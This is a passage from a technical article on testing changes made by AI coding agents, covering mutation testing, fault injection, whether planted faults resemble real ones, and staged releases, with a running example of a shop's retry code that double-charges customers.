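| Fixed rules | 71.0% | 75.4% | 72.9% |
| A model given a few examples | 55.0% | 69.5% | 52.9% |
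| An agent that explored the project | 39.8% | 63.7% | 36.2% |

The easy mutants also hid differences between the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less than three percentage points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 on rule-based mutants, but more than 27 points ahead on the agent's mutants. A team that measures its tests only with rule-based mutants could conclude that two sets of tests are equally good when one is much weaker.

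Part of the drop comes from how Sun and colleagues chose the mutants. Before the comparison, they had a model write ten sets of tests for each issue and favoured the mutants that most of the sets missed. Such mutants will be hard for other model-written tests to kill too. The 39.8% is therefore the rate for deliberately difficult faults, and the rate for typical faults could be much higher.

The detection figures may also count bad tests as successful. A test that fails on every version of a program would kill every mutant, so killing a mutant is good evidence only if the test also passes on the correct code. Sun and colleagues do not state this condition in their definition of detection, but they measured it separately. Only 29.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's sets of tests both failed on the original bug and passed on the reference patch.

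Some of the planted faults resemble the shop's double charge. In one type, the agent removes the check that makes an operation safe to repeat, so a second call has a second effect. A test that calls the operation only once cannot kill this mutant. Another type only rewords an error message, for example from "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". The project's own test fails because it compares the exact text, but many users would consider the new message just as good. A generated test that ignores the wording loses points for missing this mutant, even though it may be the better test.

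## Injecting failures into the running system

Runtime fault injection deliberately causes failures around the changed code to find out whether the program still does the right thing. It leaves the change itself as written, whereas mutation testing alters the code to find out whether the tests detect the alteration. A reply may arrive late or not at all, a service the program depends on may return an error, a disk may fill up, or a process may crash halfway through its work. Fault injection in distributed systems, whose parts run on several machines, is called chaos engineering. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, describe its purpose as finding and fixing weaknesses before they cause failures in production.

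Injecting failures is useful for testing code that rarely runs in ordinary use. In the invented shop, the agent's retry code runs only when a payment times out, so a thousand payments without a timeout don't show whether it works.

### How to run an experiment

Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2020), in *ProFIPy*, divide the design of an experiment into what to inject, when and where. Their tool plants faults in code, but the same choices arise when the surroundings fail. A team can test a change as follows:

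1. State the expected behaviour in measurable terms, such as "every paid order has exactly one charge".
2. Choose a failure, a place and a moment, such as losing the payment service's reply after it has taken the money.
3. Limit the harm by using a test copy of the system, a time limit and a switch that stops the injection.
4. Run a workload that reaches the new code, without any failure, and record the results.
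5. Run the same workload again with the failure.
6. Observe the responses, the logs, the lines that ran and the stored data.
7. Remove the failure, see whether the system recovers, and restore a clean state.
8. Compare the two runs, and if possible repeat both with the old version of the code.

Alvaro and Tymon point out in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that some companies experiment on production systems, often with live traffic. These experiments need stricter limits on harm, which fall under staged release.

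A run without injected faults shows which problems already existed. Restoring a clean state between experiments also helps, because a leftover disk or half-finished order from one could look like a failure in the next. It is also useful to inject one failure at a time, because any system breaks if enough things go wrong at once, and engineers then can't tell which failure was responsible.

### Four possible outcomes

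An injected failure can end in four ways:

- **Never activated.** The workload did not reach the code in question while the failure was in effect, so the run gives no evidence about the change.
- **Activated and tolerated.** The code met the failure, and the system still behaved as expected.
- **Visible failure.** The system crashed, hung or returned an error.
- **Silent failure.** The system reported success, but the result was wrong.

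The OpenStack experiments described earlier show why these outcomes are worth separating. De Rosa and colleagues ran 122 experiments, each with one fault planted in OpenStack's own code. In 6 of them the faulty code never ran. In 51 it ran with no observed failure, another 51 ended in a visible failure, and 14 failed silently. A team that looked only for error messages would have grouped the 14 silent failures with the 57 runs that had no observed failure.

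The 51 runs with no visible failure may not all count as "tolerated". They may include faults that damaged something the workload didn't check, as well as harmless edits. A lost reply can also cause damage that the workload doesn't check.

### What to observe, and the CRASH scale

De Rosa and colleagues used four kinds of observation because each has a blind spot. Responses show what a client would see, but a program can respond "success" after doing the wrong thing. Logs can reveal errors that never reach the client, but only if a programmer wrote code to log them. Coverage shows whether the faulty code ran, but not whether the result was right. Checks of the actual state can find a wrong result despite a successful response, but only in the data that someone thought to check. For OpenStack's disks, the test checked the state by writing data and reading it back.

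They graded the failures on the CRASH scale, named after its five classes and adapted here to cloud services. The last column adds up their results for all the experiments:

| Class | What happens | What reveals it | Runs out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A service crashes as it starts, which blocks the workload | Logs, responses | 12 |
| Restart | An operation hangs until someone restarts it | A time limit | 0 |
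| Abort | An operation fails at once with an error | Responses | 17 |
| Silent | The response reports success, but the result is unusable or inconsistent | A check of the state | 14 |
| Hindering | An error appears late, after a check has already found the problem | A check of the state, then responses | 22 |

The order of the letters is a poor guide to how much harm a failure does. A service that crashes at startup is easy to notice and may do little lasting damage, while a silent failure can continue for weeks.

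### The double charge over 1,000 orders

Suppose the shop runs a test copy of its website against the payment service's test system. A small program between the two passes every request on but discards 5% of the replies at random. The workload places 1,000 orders, and nobody resubmits an order that fails. The expected results are:

| Version of the function | Replies lost | Orders reported as paid | Orders charged more than once |
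|---|---|---|---|
| Old, without a retry | None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Old, without a retry | 5% | About 950 | 0 |
| Agent's retry | None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Agent's retry | 5% | About 1,000 | About 50 |
| Repaired, one key per order | 5% | About 1,000 | 0 |

With the agent's version, the first reply goes missing for about 50 orders, and the retry charges each of those customers again. An order reports failure only if all three replies go missing, which happens about once in 8,000 orders, so in most runs every response reports success.

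The old version also harmed about 50 customers, who paid and then saw an error page, but that failure was visible. The agent's change made the failure silent, so a team that compared only error rates would conclude that the change had fixed the problem.

The other observations don't reveal the extra charges either. Coverage shows only that the retry ran, and the agent's loop logs nothing. A check of the shop's own database passes because it contains 1,000 orders, each marked as paid once. To find the extra charges, the team has to count the charges for each order in the payment service's records. A total could mislead if another fault left some orders uncharged, since the missing charges would offset the extra ones.

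The last row of the table also shows whether the payment service's test system honours the key. The earlier test could not show this because it used a stand-in for the service.

A final balance can also hide repeated actions. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of actions that agents take through software tools, counted the operations that reached the target system, because writing the same value twice leaves the same result as writing it once. When replies were lost or delayed, its simpler setups repeated an action in 33 of 50 trials. A setup that recorded its actions and prevented duplicates repeated nothing in 100 trials, but the outcome remained uncertain in all 100 because it had no step for resolving unfinished actions after a crash. With that step, it recovered every time. The shop should therefore check that each order ends up clearly paid or unpaid, as well as that no customer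 pays twice.

A test can also miss a duplicate if a delayed request takes effect after the test counts the results. In one of Li's simulations, an agent retried a post that had timed out, and the first request took effect 90 seconds into the simulation, so a count before then would have shown only one post.

A badly designed key can also fail when a retry is delayed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a key calculated partly from the time interval in which the request falls. If the code recalculates such a key for a retry in the next interval, the key will differ. A test that drops a reply and retries immediately would usually miss this failure.

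### Why error-handling code deserves the effort

The best-known evidence for testing error handling predates AI coding agents. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 serious user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of those 48, the program had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly.

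Yuan and colleagues conclude that simple tests of error handling could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the failures, the error handler did nothing useful, shut down far too much of the system or still contained a note to finish it later. One unfinished handler disabled a production cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty part of the handler would have exposed the fault.

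The sample leaves out every error that a program handled correctly, so the 92% figure is not the share of error handlers that are wrong. The systems were also mature and well tested, so the easier faults in their ordinary code had probably been fixed already. Error handling played a part in only 25% of the non-catastrophic failures.

Most of the 198 failures in the same study needed several events, usually in a particular order, which is a reason not to inject faults at random. But 98% of the failures needed no more than three machines, and the researchers judged that a unit test, which exercises a small part of a program, could reproduce 77%. They suggest starting from an error handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

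Programs often handle errors by retrying the failed operation. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again* (Stoica, Sethi et al., 2024) examined 70 retry bugs from eight Java applications. The bugs fell into three groups of similar size: retrying after the wrong errors or failing to retry after the right ones, retrying too fast or too often, and retrying without first cleaning up after the failed attempt. Nearly 10% of the applications' unit tests reached code that could retry, but they almost never triggered a retry because nothing failed during the tests.

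The tool WASABI uses GPT-4 and conventional program analysis to find code that retries failed operations. It then reruns the existing tests and injects the errors that should trigger a retry. This exposed 42 bugs. Static analysis, which analyses code without running it, found 87 bugs, including only 20 of those 42. It could examine code that no test reached, but it was more prone to false alarms, and it missed bugs that depend on the state of the running system.

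Besides the double charge, the shop's retry has a fault of this kind, because it tries again immediately after a timeout. If the payment service is slow because it has too many requests, the shop may send up to three requests for each order and make the overload worse. A team could find this fault by injecting a delay while many customers are paying at once, but not by dropping one reply in a test with a single order.

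### Choosing where to inject

A program may call dozens of services, each of which can fail in several ways. The tool Filibuster (Meiklejohn, 2021) explores these failures systematically. It starts with a test that passes when nothing fails. Whenever the test reaches a call to another service, Filibuster schedules more runs in which that call fails, for example with a timeout or a refused connection. A failed call may lead the program to contact a service it would not otherwise use, so Filibuster schedules failures there too. It resets the services between runs and continues until it has explored every path.

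The number of runs can grow quickly. If a test makes five calls and each can succeed, time out or lose its connection, there are up to 243 (3⁵) combinations. With ten calls there are up to 59,049.

The original test will often fail under fault injection because its assertions cover only the case where everything works. The developer then adds assertions that apply only when a particular service has failed. In Meiklejohn's example, an audiobook must still play if the service that collects statistics is down.

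This approach would soon reach the shop's retry, but it would expose the double charge only if the tool let the request through before reporting a timeout, and only if the developer's assertion counted the charges. Filibuster doesn't cover replies with wrong or garbled contents, and it has to hook into the libraries that services use to communicate. *Automated Network-Level Fault Injection Testing of Microservice Architectures* injects failures into the network instead, so its method works with more kinds of systems.

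Testing every possible failure is impractical when failures can also occur inside a service. ZooKeeper, which coordinates the machines in a distributed system, performs hundreds to thousands of operations per second that could fail. Wu, Pan and Huang (2024), in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, built Legolas to choose which of such operations to make fail. It analyses the code for signs that a component has entered a distinct stage of its work, such as saving a snapshot of its data. It then spreads the injections over these stages so that a constantly running loop does not use up all the attempts.

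Legolas found 20 new bugs in six large systems. Wu, Pan and Huang then tested other ways of choosing the injection point on the same 20 bugs. Random choice exposed 3 of them, and injecting only when a component entered a new stage exposed 8. The gap is large, although the comparison favours Legolas because it leaves out any bugs that only the other methods would have found.

For each system, the experiments took about 3 to 55 hours, and a graduate student then needed one to two weeks to confirm the bugs. That is too slow to do for every change, but a team could reserve it for risky changes or major releases. Legolas's standard checks look for crashes, clients that stall or report errors, and warnings in the logs. They would miss the double charge unless the team added a check of the payment records.

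After a production failure, a team can use a tool called Anduril to search for the fault, and the moment to inject it, that would reproduce the failure. *Efficient Reproduction of Fault-Induced Failures* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anduril succeeded in all 22 cases tried, in a median of 8 minutes. The team could then repeat the same injection on later changes to check that the failure does not return.

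### Crashing code that models wrote

There is little direct evidence about AI-written code. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) say they know of no earlier study that crashed application code written by a language model and examined what was left after a rerun. They had ten models write code for 24 everyday tasks, such as refunding an order or sending queued emails. Their test system crashed each working solution just before it wrote to a database, changed a file or sent an email, then ran it again, as an operator would after a failed job.

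One AI-generated function credits a customer and then marks the order as refunded. If the server crashes between these steps and the function runs again, the result depends on a setting in Python's database library. In the default mode, the library groups the two writes into a transaction, so the crash discards the credit and the customer is refunded only once. In autocommit mode, the library saves each write immediately, so the second run refunds the customer again.

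The researchers ran every database solution in both modes. Of the 1,092 working solutions that never left the data half-updated in the default mode, 54% left it half-updated in autocommit mode. Reading the code would often not have revealed the problem. Some solutions used a Python construct that looks like a transaction but does not open one in autocommit mode, and 73% of these were safe only because of the default. *CAFault* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes testers of distributed systems for typically injecting faults under one fixed default configuration. A change that survives a crash test may therefore need a second test under its users' settings.

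The default mode offers little help with files and emails. A crash still left 60% of working solutions unsafe on tasks that combined a database with an outside effect, and 68% on tasks that used only files. In a typical case, a function sent an email and then recorded that it had done so. A crash between the two steps made the next run send the email again. The prompt had mentioned that the email service accepted an idempotency key, but the function did not use one.

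The order and grouping of the writes mattered more than error handling, and better error handlers would not have prevented most of these failures. Mahmud and colleagues tested both errors that the code could catch and crashes that ended the process immediately, and the verdict differed between the two for only 5 solutions.

In the default mode, asking for crash safety in the prompt reduced the share of unsafe solutions from 26% to 6% for four larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 50% to 37% for six smaller coding models. The larger models repaired 85% to 98% of unsafe solutions at the first attempt when told that testing had found the code unsafe. Adding details of the failing crash raised the average success rate of all ten models by only about three percentage points, so the test may help with repair mainly by showing that something is wrong.

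These rates apply to short functions that models wrote from a single prompt, without tests or tools. An agent that can run its code might do better, although a test in the default mode would give the same false reassurance. The study did not compare the models with human programmers or measure how often such faults occur in agents' changes to large existing programs.

### Letting models design the experiments

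Models can also plan the failures. Kikuta and colleagues built ChaosEater, which uses language models to define the expected behaviour, plan and run the experiment, and change the system in response. They tried it on one small and one large system managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. These case studies show that models can complete the whole process, but not how many faults the experiments miss. An obvious risk is that a model defines the expected behaviour poorly. If it defined the shop as healthy as long as 99% of orders reported success, the experiment would miss the double charge.

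*LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) tested models on a narrower task. Three open models wrote 663 tests for two running systems, and the study identified 9 distinct failure modes in the system with 6 services and 14 in the one with 27. The tests sent faulty inputs to otherwise working services, so they don't show how well models choose which reply to lose or which process to crash.

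## Checking whether injected faults resemble real ones

Teams use mutation testing and fault injection to learn how their tests and systems would respond to the faults that programmers and agents make by accident, but both methods measure the response to planted faults. If the planted faults are easier to catch than real ones, or cause a different kind of failure, good results will give false confidence.

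### Three kinds of resemblance

A planted fault can resemble a real one in three ways:

- **Appearance.** The edit looks like a mistake that a programmer would make, such as leaving out an argument.
- **Detection.** The tests that catch the planted fault also catch the real one.
- **Effect.** The planted fault causes the same sort of failure in use, such as a crash or a wrong result that nobody notices.

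An injected fault can resemble real ones in one way but not in others. Lowering the shop's retry limit from three to two looks like an ordinary mistake, but a test that catches it by counting attempts would still miss the double charge caused by the agent's missing key. Charging every card twice doesn't look like a mistake a programmer would make, but a test that drops a reply and then counts the charges would catch both that fault and the missing key.

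Injected faults need to resemble real ones in how tests detect them if a team wants to know how good its tests are, and in their effects if it wants to know whether its alarms and recovery procedures work. Resemblance in appearance is the easiest to judge, because anyone can read the edit, but it is only weak evidence of the other two kinds.

### The two assumptions behind mutants

A mutant differs from the original program by one small edit, whereas many real faults are larger. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) names two assumptions that justify using mutants anyway. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so a small edit can imitate their mistakes. The coupling effect, which DeMillo and colleagues described in 1978, is that tests that catch every simple fault will also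 catch more complex ones.

Researchers can check the second assumption on past bugs. A real fault is coupled to a mutant if the tests that reveal the fault also kill the mutant and the other tests do not. A developer who had seen that mutant survive and written a test to kill it might also have caught the real fault.

### How often real faults are coupled to mutants

The best-known measurement comes from Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and, for each fault, built two versions of the program that differed only by the fix. They also built pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that developers had added or strengthened to expose the fault. They then planted about 230,000 mutants in the corrected code and checked whether the extra test killed any that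 the other tests had missed.

The extra test killed additional mutants for 73% of the faults. This is partly because a test that runs new lines will probably kill some mutants in those lines, whatever else it checks. Of the 480 pairs of test suites, the extra test ran new lines in 222, and it killed additional mutants in 94% of those. In the other 258 pairs, it did so in 59%.

The 59% figure better reflects what mutation testing adds, because a coverage report would already have shown the lines that no test ran. In those 258 pairs, the extra test killed only two more mutants on average. A tool that shows developers a small sample of mutants, as Google's does, could easily leave out both.

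Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. For 25 of them, a stronger version of an existing rule would have produced a suitable mutant. In one of these, the program searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and in others, arguments were in the wrong order. Another 7 needed a new rule, such as one that removes a call that makes text safe to put on a web page. They could think of no suitable rule for the other 63, which were more than one in six of all the faults.

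The 73% figure is probably too high for the full range of faults that users encounter. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 bug fixes and kept the 357 that they could reproduce with a developer's test and separate from unrelated edits. They excluded some only because the old code no longer compiled. But they also excluded any fault that no test revealed, which would include many that appear only under heavy load. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary, later studies also found high rates of coupling in production code at Google and in a larger collection of Java bugs.

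### What a higher mutation score predicts

Just and colleagues also found, across 35,141 automatically generated test suites, that suites with higher mutation scores (the share of mutants they kill) were better at detecting real faults. This link was stronger than the one between code coverage and real fault detection, and it held when two suites were compared only on code that both ran.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this comparison ignored suite size. A suite with more tests will usually kill more mutants and find more faults, so the two numbers can rise together even if neither helps predict the other. They drew many suites from large pools of tests for nine C and Java programs. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection became weak once they controlled for size, but the highest-scoring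 suites still found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

A third finding reconciles these two results. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults in the study. Suppose 5 of 1,000 mutants behave like a certain real fault. A suite that kills 800 mutants could miss all five, while one that kills 700 could catch them all, so a score of 80% rather than 70% is little evidence that a suite would detect this fault. But a suite that kills 999 of the 1,000 must have killed at least four of the five.

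A moderate mutation score is therefore a poor measure of how good a set of tests is, and the difference between two moderate scores is an even worse basis for choosing between two sets. Google's practice of showing developers individual surviving mutants instead of a score fits this evidence.

The disagreement over scores is old. Papadakis and colleagues point out that two earlier studies used the same C program, with the same 38 real faults, and reached opposite conclusions. In one of them, Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults and found that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones.

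### Planting the fault in the right place

A realistic edit in the wrong part of a program is a poor substitute for a real fault. *IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) uses bug reports to choose where to inject faults. It searches the program for code whose wording matches the report, then applies common repairs in reverse, for example by removing a check that a repair would typically add.

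Khanfir and colleagues tried to imitate 157 real faults from two Java projects, planting up to 100 faults for each real one. IBIR produced at least one fault coupled to the real one in 36% of cases, while the same number of random mutants did so in less than 1%. The result for random mutants is compatible with the 73% that Just and colleagues found, because they planted every mutant their tool could make in the code that needed fixing, while Khanfir and colleagues spread a small number over the whole project.

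They also measured resemblance in detection on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing which tests fail on the planted fault and which fail on the real one:

```
                       tests that fail on both
similarity  =  ──────────────────────────────────────────────
               √(tests that fail on the planted fault
                          ×  tests that fail on the real fault)
```

If 9 tests fail on the planted fault, 4 fail on the real one and 2 fail on both, the similarity is 2/√(9 × 4), or about 0.33.

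Across the whole project, IBIR's faults had an average similarity of 0.166, compared with 0.002 for random mutants. When Khanfir and colleagues restricted both methods to the classes that contained the real fault, the averages were 0.240 and 0.114. Much of IBIR's advantage therefore came from where it injected faults. They cite earlier work by Natella and colleagues and by Chekam and colleagues, which also found that a mutant's usefulness depends on both its type and its location.

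A team checking a change already knows roughly where to look, since a new fault is likely to be in or near the changed lines. The team cannot use IBIR in the same way, because nobody has yet reported a bug in the new code.

The newest methods use language models to imitate past bugs. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe SMART, which finds real bugs in code similar to the function being mutated and gives them to a model as examples. They tested it on 1,991 Java bugs, 1,290 of them from short solutions to programming contest problems. On average, 92.61% of the tests that revealed a real bug also detected at least one of SMART's mutants, compared with 57.86% for the better of two earlier methods.

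The 92.61% is based on a looser criterion than the 73% of Just and colleagues, since it counts a mutant even if tests that miss the real bug also kill it. The planted fault in the worked example above would meet this criterion but not the stricter definition of coupling, because 7 of the 9 tests that catch it pass on the real fault. The average similarity of SMART's mutants was only 0.38, and the researchers had planted them in functions they knew had contained the bug.

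The stage at which someone plants the fault can matter as well. A deep learning program gets its behaviour from training on data, so a tester can either damage the data or the training code and then train the model, or damage a finished model directly. Ahmed and colleagues compared the two approaches on 86 real faults, most of them in training code and the rest in data. They used two measures:

- **Coupling strength** is roughly the share of the inputs exposing the mutant that also expose the real fault.
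- **Behavioural similarity** is the number of inputs that expose both, divided by the number that expose either.

Mutants planted before training had the higher typical coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the higher similarity for 64, counting ties in their favour. Most of the rules for making them produced mutants with a typical coupling strength above 0.5 but a similarity of only about 0.15 to 0.25. For example, suppose 10 inputs expose a mutant, 40 expose the real fault and 6 expose both. The coupling strength is 6/10, or 0.6, but the similarity is 6/44, or 0.14. Catching the mutant is then a fair sign that the tests would catch the fault, although 34 inputs expose only the fault.

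These figures do not apply to ordinary programs, but they suggest that a planted fault is more realistic if it enters at the point where people make the mistake. This approach can be slow, since training all the mutants took days for some of the programs.

### Faults that survive until release

Tests catch many faults before release, so an experiment on a running system should imitate the ones that get through, which researchers call residual faults. De Rosa and colleagues, who ran the OpenStack experiments described earlier, cite a 2013 paper by Natella and colleagues to warn that arbitrary edits may not reflect developers' mistakes and can lead to wrong conclusions. One response is to base the rules for injecting faults on bugs found in use. G-SWFIT, which Durães and Madeira published in 2006, does this with rules that leave out a call, pass a wrong argument or remove a check.

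Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori (2025), in *PyResBugs*, collected 5,007 residual faults from Python projects, each with the faulty code, the corrected code and a record of the bug. The most common types were:

| Type of fault | Share of the collection |
|---|---|
| A call lacks an argument | 10.78% |
| A check is missing, along with the code it controls | 10.11% |
| A large part of the algorithm is wrong | 7.92% |
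| The code calls the wrong function, with different arguments | 6.64% |
| The code passes the wrong variable to a function | 5.77% |

In the two most common types of fault, something is missing from the code. The shop's double charge is an example of the first type, because the call to the payment service lacks a key. None of Google's five mutation rules removes an argument from a call, and Just and colleagues found five real faults that only such a rule could have imitated.

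The shares describe the bugs in PyResBugs, not Python faults in general. Most of those bugs came from 11 existing collections, several of which cover only security holes or one kind of software. PyResBugs also leaves out configuration files and build scripts, and includes only faults inside a single function.

### Similar failure counts, different failures

De Rosa and colleagues used PyResBugs to train two language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, to inject faults. They compared the models with ProFIPy, which applies fixed rules. Each model received a function from OpenStack and an instruction to inject one realistic fault. Every faulty version then ran the same workload, which created a virtual machine, attached a disk to it, wrote and read data, restarted the machine and deleted everything.

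Of the 122 experiments, 66 altered Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines, and 56 altered Cinder, which manages disks. ProFIPy supplied 43 of the faults, DeepSeek 38 and Qwen 41. Because the three did not alter exactly the same functions, the fairest comparison covers the 37 functions that they all altered, 20 of them in Nova:

| Result | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
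| Faulty code ran (37 shared functions) | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| Observed failure (37 shared functions) | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Catastrophic failure (20 shared Nova functions) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Silent failure (20 shared Nova functions) | 7 | 2 | 4 |

Faults from ProFIPy, DeepSeek and Qwen caused failures at similar rates, but the two models' faults more often crashed a service as it started, while ProFIPy's more often led to a false report of success. ProFIPy usually alters one expression or statement, so the program often keeps running with a wrong value. The models tend to rewrite more of a function, which can stop the service from starting. ProFIPy's faults also spread to other components more often, in 26.1% of its Nova runs compared with 9.5% for DeepSeek and 13.6% for Qwen.

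The choice of injector could therefore change what a team concludes about its system. A team that tested its alarms with only the models' faults might overestimate them, because a crash at startup is easy to detect. Using only ProFIPy's faults would teach the team little about recovery from such a crash.

The models had the clear advantage of being able to adapt a fault to the surrounding code. In one case, a model rewrote an error handler so that a disk appeared to be attached after the attachment had failed. ProFIPy's rule for the same function removed every call whose name contained "volume". Somebody would have had to think of the model's fault beforehand to write a rule for it.

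The numbers are so small that a gap at least as large as 1 out of 20 against 6 out of 20 would arise by chance about 9% of the time if ProFIPy and DeepSeek did not differ. De Rosa and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive. They also kept the first version from each model that ran, without checking whether it contained exactly one fault, and they studied one old version of OpenStack under one workload.

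The part of the system where a fault was injected affected the outcome at least as much as the source of the fault. No injector caused a catastrophic failure in Cinder, where error handlers stopped many faults from spreading. When both models altered the same function, the two failures were of the same class in only 55% of cases in Nova and 71% in Cinder, but the faults spread equally far in 80% of cases in Nova and 88% in Cinder.

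De Rosa and colleagues compared the injectors only with each other, so the experiment does not show which one is the most realistic. That would require comparing the injected faults' failures with those that real OpenStack bugs caused in use. Training a model on real bugs may make its faults look more like real ones, but they could still cause a different mix of failures than real bugs do.

### What injected faults leave out

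Some real faults have no planted equivalent, or have one only in circumstances that a team reviewing a change does not have.

**Omitted code.** A mutation tool can delete code but cannot point to code that was never there. The coupling studies partly hide this problem. Just and colleagues and Khanfir and colleagues planted their mutants in the corrected programs, where the missing code had been added and a mutation rule could remove it again. A team reviewing a faulty change does not have the corrected version, which is why no mutant of the agent's retry points to the missing key. Published coupling rates may therefore overstate how often mutation testing would have led a reviewer to an omission.

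Mutation testing can miss faults caused by misunderstood requirements. Suppose the shop's policy is to apply a discount after adding the delivery fee, but an agent applies it before. If the agent writes tests with the same misunderstanding, those tests can kill every mutant of the calculation and still enforce the wrong price.

Most mutation tools edit one place at a time, usually inside a function. The structural failures that Mothukuri and Parizi found came from mismatches between files, such as code that reads a setting no file declares. A tool could imitate some of these failures by renaming a setting in only one file, but neither Google's rules nor a collection of single-function bugs would lead it to do so.

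A mutant that survives a unit test doesn't show whether retries will overwhelm a slow payment service, or what happens when a disk returns damaged data. Runtime fault injection can imitate delays, lost messages and storage errors. De Rosa and colleagues note that such tools mainly model these events rather than mistakes in the code. The double charge requires both a runtime event and a coding mistake.

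### Whether the assumptions hold for AI-written code

The assumption that programmers write nearly correct code may hold for the behaviour of an agent's code but not for its text. A strong agent's wrong change often handles the main case and passes the existing tests. But its text may be far from correct, since SWE-ABS classified most of the errors it examined as wrong logic or incomplete fixes, not small slips. Completing a fix can require new code in several places, so a mutant with one altered operator does not resemble an incomplete fix of this kind.

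Faults made by AI agents may not be coupled to mutants as often as faults made by people. The coupling studies described here took their bugs from project histories, programming contests and public collections, and none reports separate results for faults made by AI agents. The 73% coupling rate that Just and colleagues found in Java programs in 2014 is therefore only a rough starting point for estimating the rate in agents' changes today.

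SWE-ABS added tests to kill model-written mutants, and those tests also rejected some agent-written patches that had passed every earlier test. This indirectly suggests that some faults in agents' patches are coupled to such mutants, but it does not show what fraction are.

Researchers could compare injected faults with real ones directly, using existing material. They could plant mutants in the reference patches for a set of issues, treat agents' wrong patches for the same issues as the real faults, and count how many of those faults are coupled to the mutants. They would need mutants from both the model that wrote the patches and a different one, since a model may miss the same case when writing patches and when writing mutants.

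### Replaying fifty escaped bugs

A team does not have to rely on rates from other people's programs. It can measure coupling on its own code, using bugs that passed all its tests and reached users:

1. Take the 50 most recent bugs of this kind, without choosing among them. Note whether a person or an agent wrote each faulty change.
2. For each bug, restore the corrected code and the tests as they stood before anyone found the bug.
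3. Find or write a test that reveals the bug, and confirm that it fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code.
4. Plant mutants in the functions that the fix altered, using the team's usual tool and settings.
5. Run the old tests and the revealing test. The bug is coupled if the revealing test kills a mutant that the old tests leave alive.
6. Record whether the revealing test ran any lines that the old tests had missed. If it did, a coverage report might have exposed the gap more cheaply.
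7. Plant mutants in the faulty code as well, and ask a programmer who doesn't know the bug which tests the survivors suggest. This shows whether the mutants would have helped during review, when the corrected code did not exist.

Bugs that no test can reproduce should stay among the 50 and count as uncoupled. Dropping them would remove many of the faults that mutants imitate worst, such as those that depend on load.

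If 32 of the 50 bugs are coupled, the rate is 64%, but with so few bugs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The team should treat the other 18 as unmeasured, because even a perfect mutation score would be no evidence that its tests catch faults like those. Multiplying a mutation score of 90% by 64% would not show that the tests catch 58% of real faults, because the 90% is a share of mutants and the 64% is a share of bugs that had already escaped.

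The team could choose further tests based on the causes of the 18 unmeasured bugs. To find missing code, it could generate tests from the stated purpose of each change. To find bugs that appear only when a service is slow or a reply goes missing, it could inject those failures into a test copy of the system.

The team should repeat the check when it adopts a new agent, since the new agent may make different mistakes. Comparing agents' bugs with people's requires a larger sample. With 25 bugs from each, either rate could be off by almost 20 percentage points, so the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference.

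## Releasing the change in stages

Tests and injected failures run a change under conditions that somebody thought of, but some faults appear only under conditions that real users create. Google's *Canarying Releases*, part of the company's published guidance on running online services, assumes that some defects will get through, because test environments never match the live system exactly and tests don't cover every case. If a team sends a change to every server at once, its defects go everywhere too. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it 5% of the traffic instead of all of it reduces failures from 20% of all requests to 1% while engineers find out what is wrong.

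### Ways to limit exposure

Copying real traffic is the method that affects users least. The old version keeps serving users while the new version receives a copy of each request. Engineers compare the two sets of responses and discard the new version's. This works well for code that only reads data, but it is dangerous for code that changes data or triggers actions such as payments. If the invented shop copied its orders to the agent's new version, that version would charge every customer a second time. The shop could connect the new version to the payment service's test system, but it would then learn nothing about how the new version works with the real one.

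A feature switch, also called a feature flag, is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program runs. A team can install new code on every server with the switch off, then turn it on for its own staff and later for a growing share of customers. Beyer, Murphy and colleagues (2020) add in *Google SRE工作手册*, the Chinese edition of Google's handbook, that if one feature in a release causes problems, the team can turn off that feature and keep the rest. Someone has to build the switch in beforehand. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* that adding one during an outage requires a deployment, which is what the team is trying to avoid.

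In a canary release, engineers run the new version on a few servers and compare them over the same period with the servers still running the old version, which serve as a control. Google advises against replacing the whole system and comparing its behaviour before and after, because people use a service differently on a Monday than at the weekend, and this difference in use can look like an effect of the change.

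Most large companies then widen the release through a series of groups, often called rings. At Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a change passes through a staging environment, a canary group and a pilot group. It then goes to a lightly used region, a busier region, half of the paired regions and finally the other half. According to paddo, Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to release a change everywhere, while the hosting company Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, spending six hours at each stage.

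### The decisions at each stage

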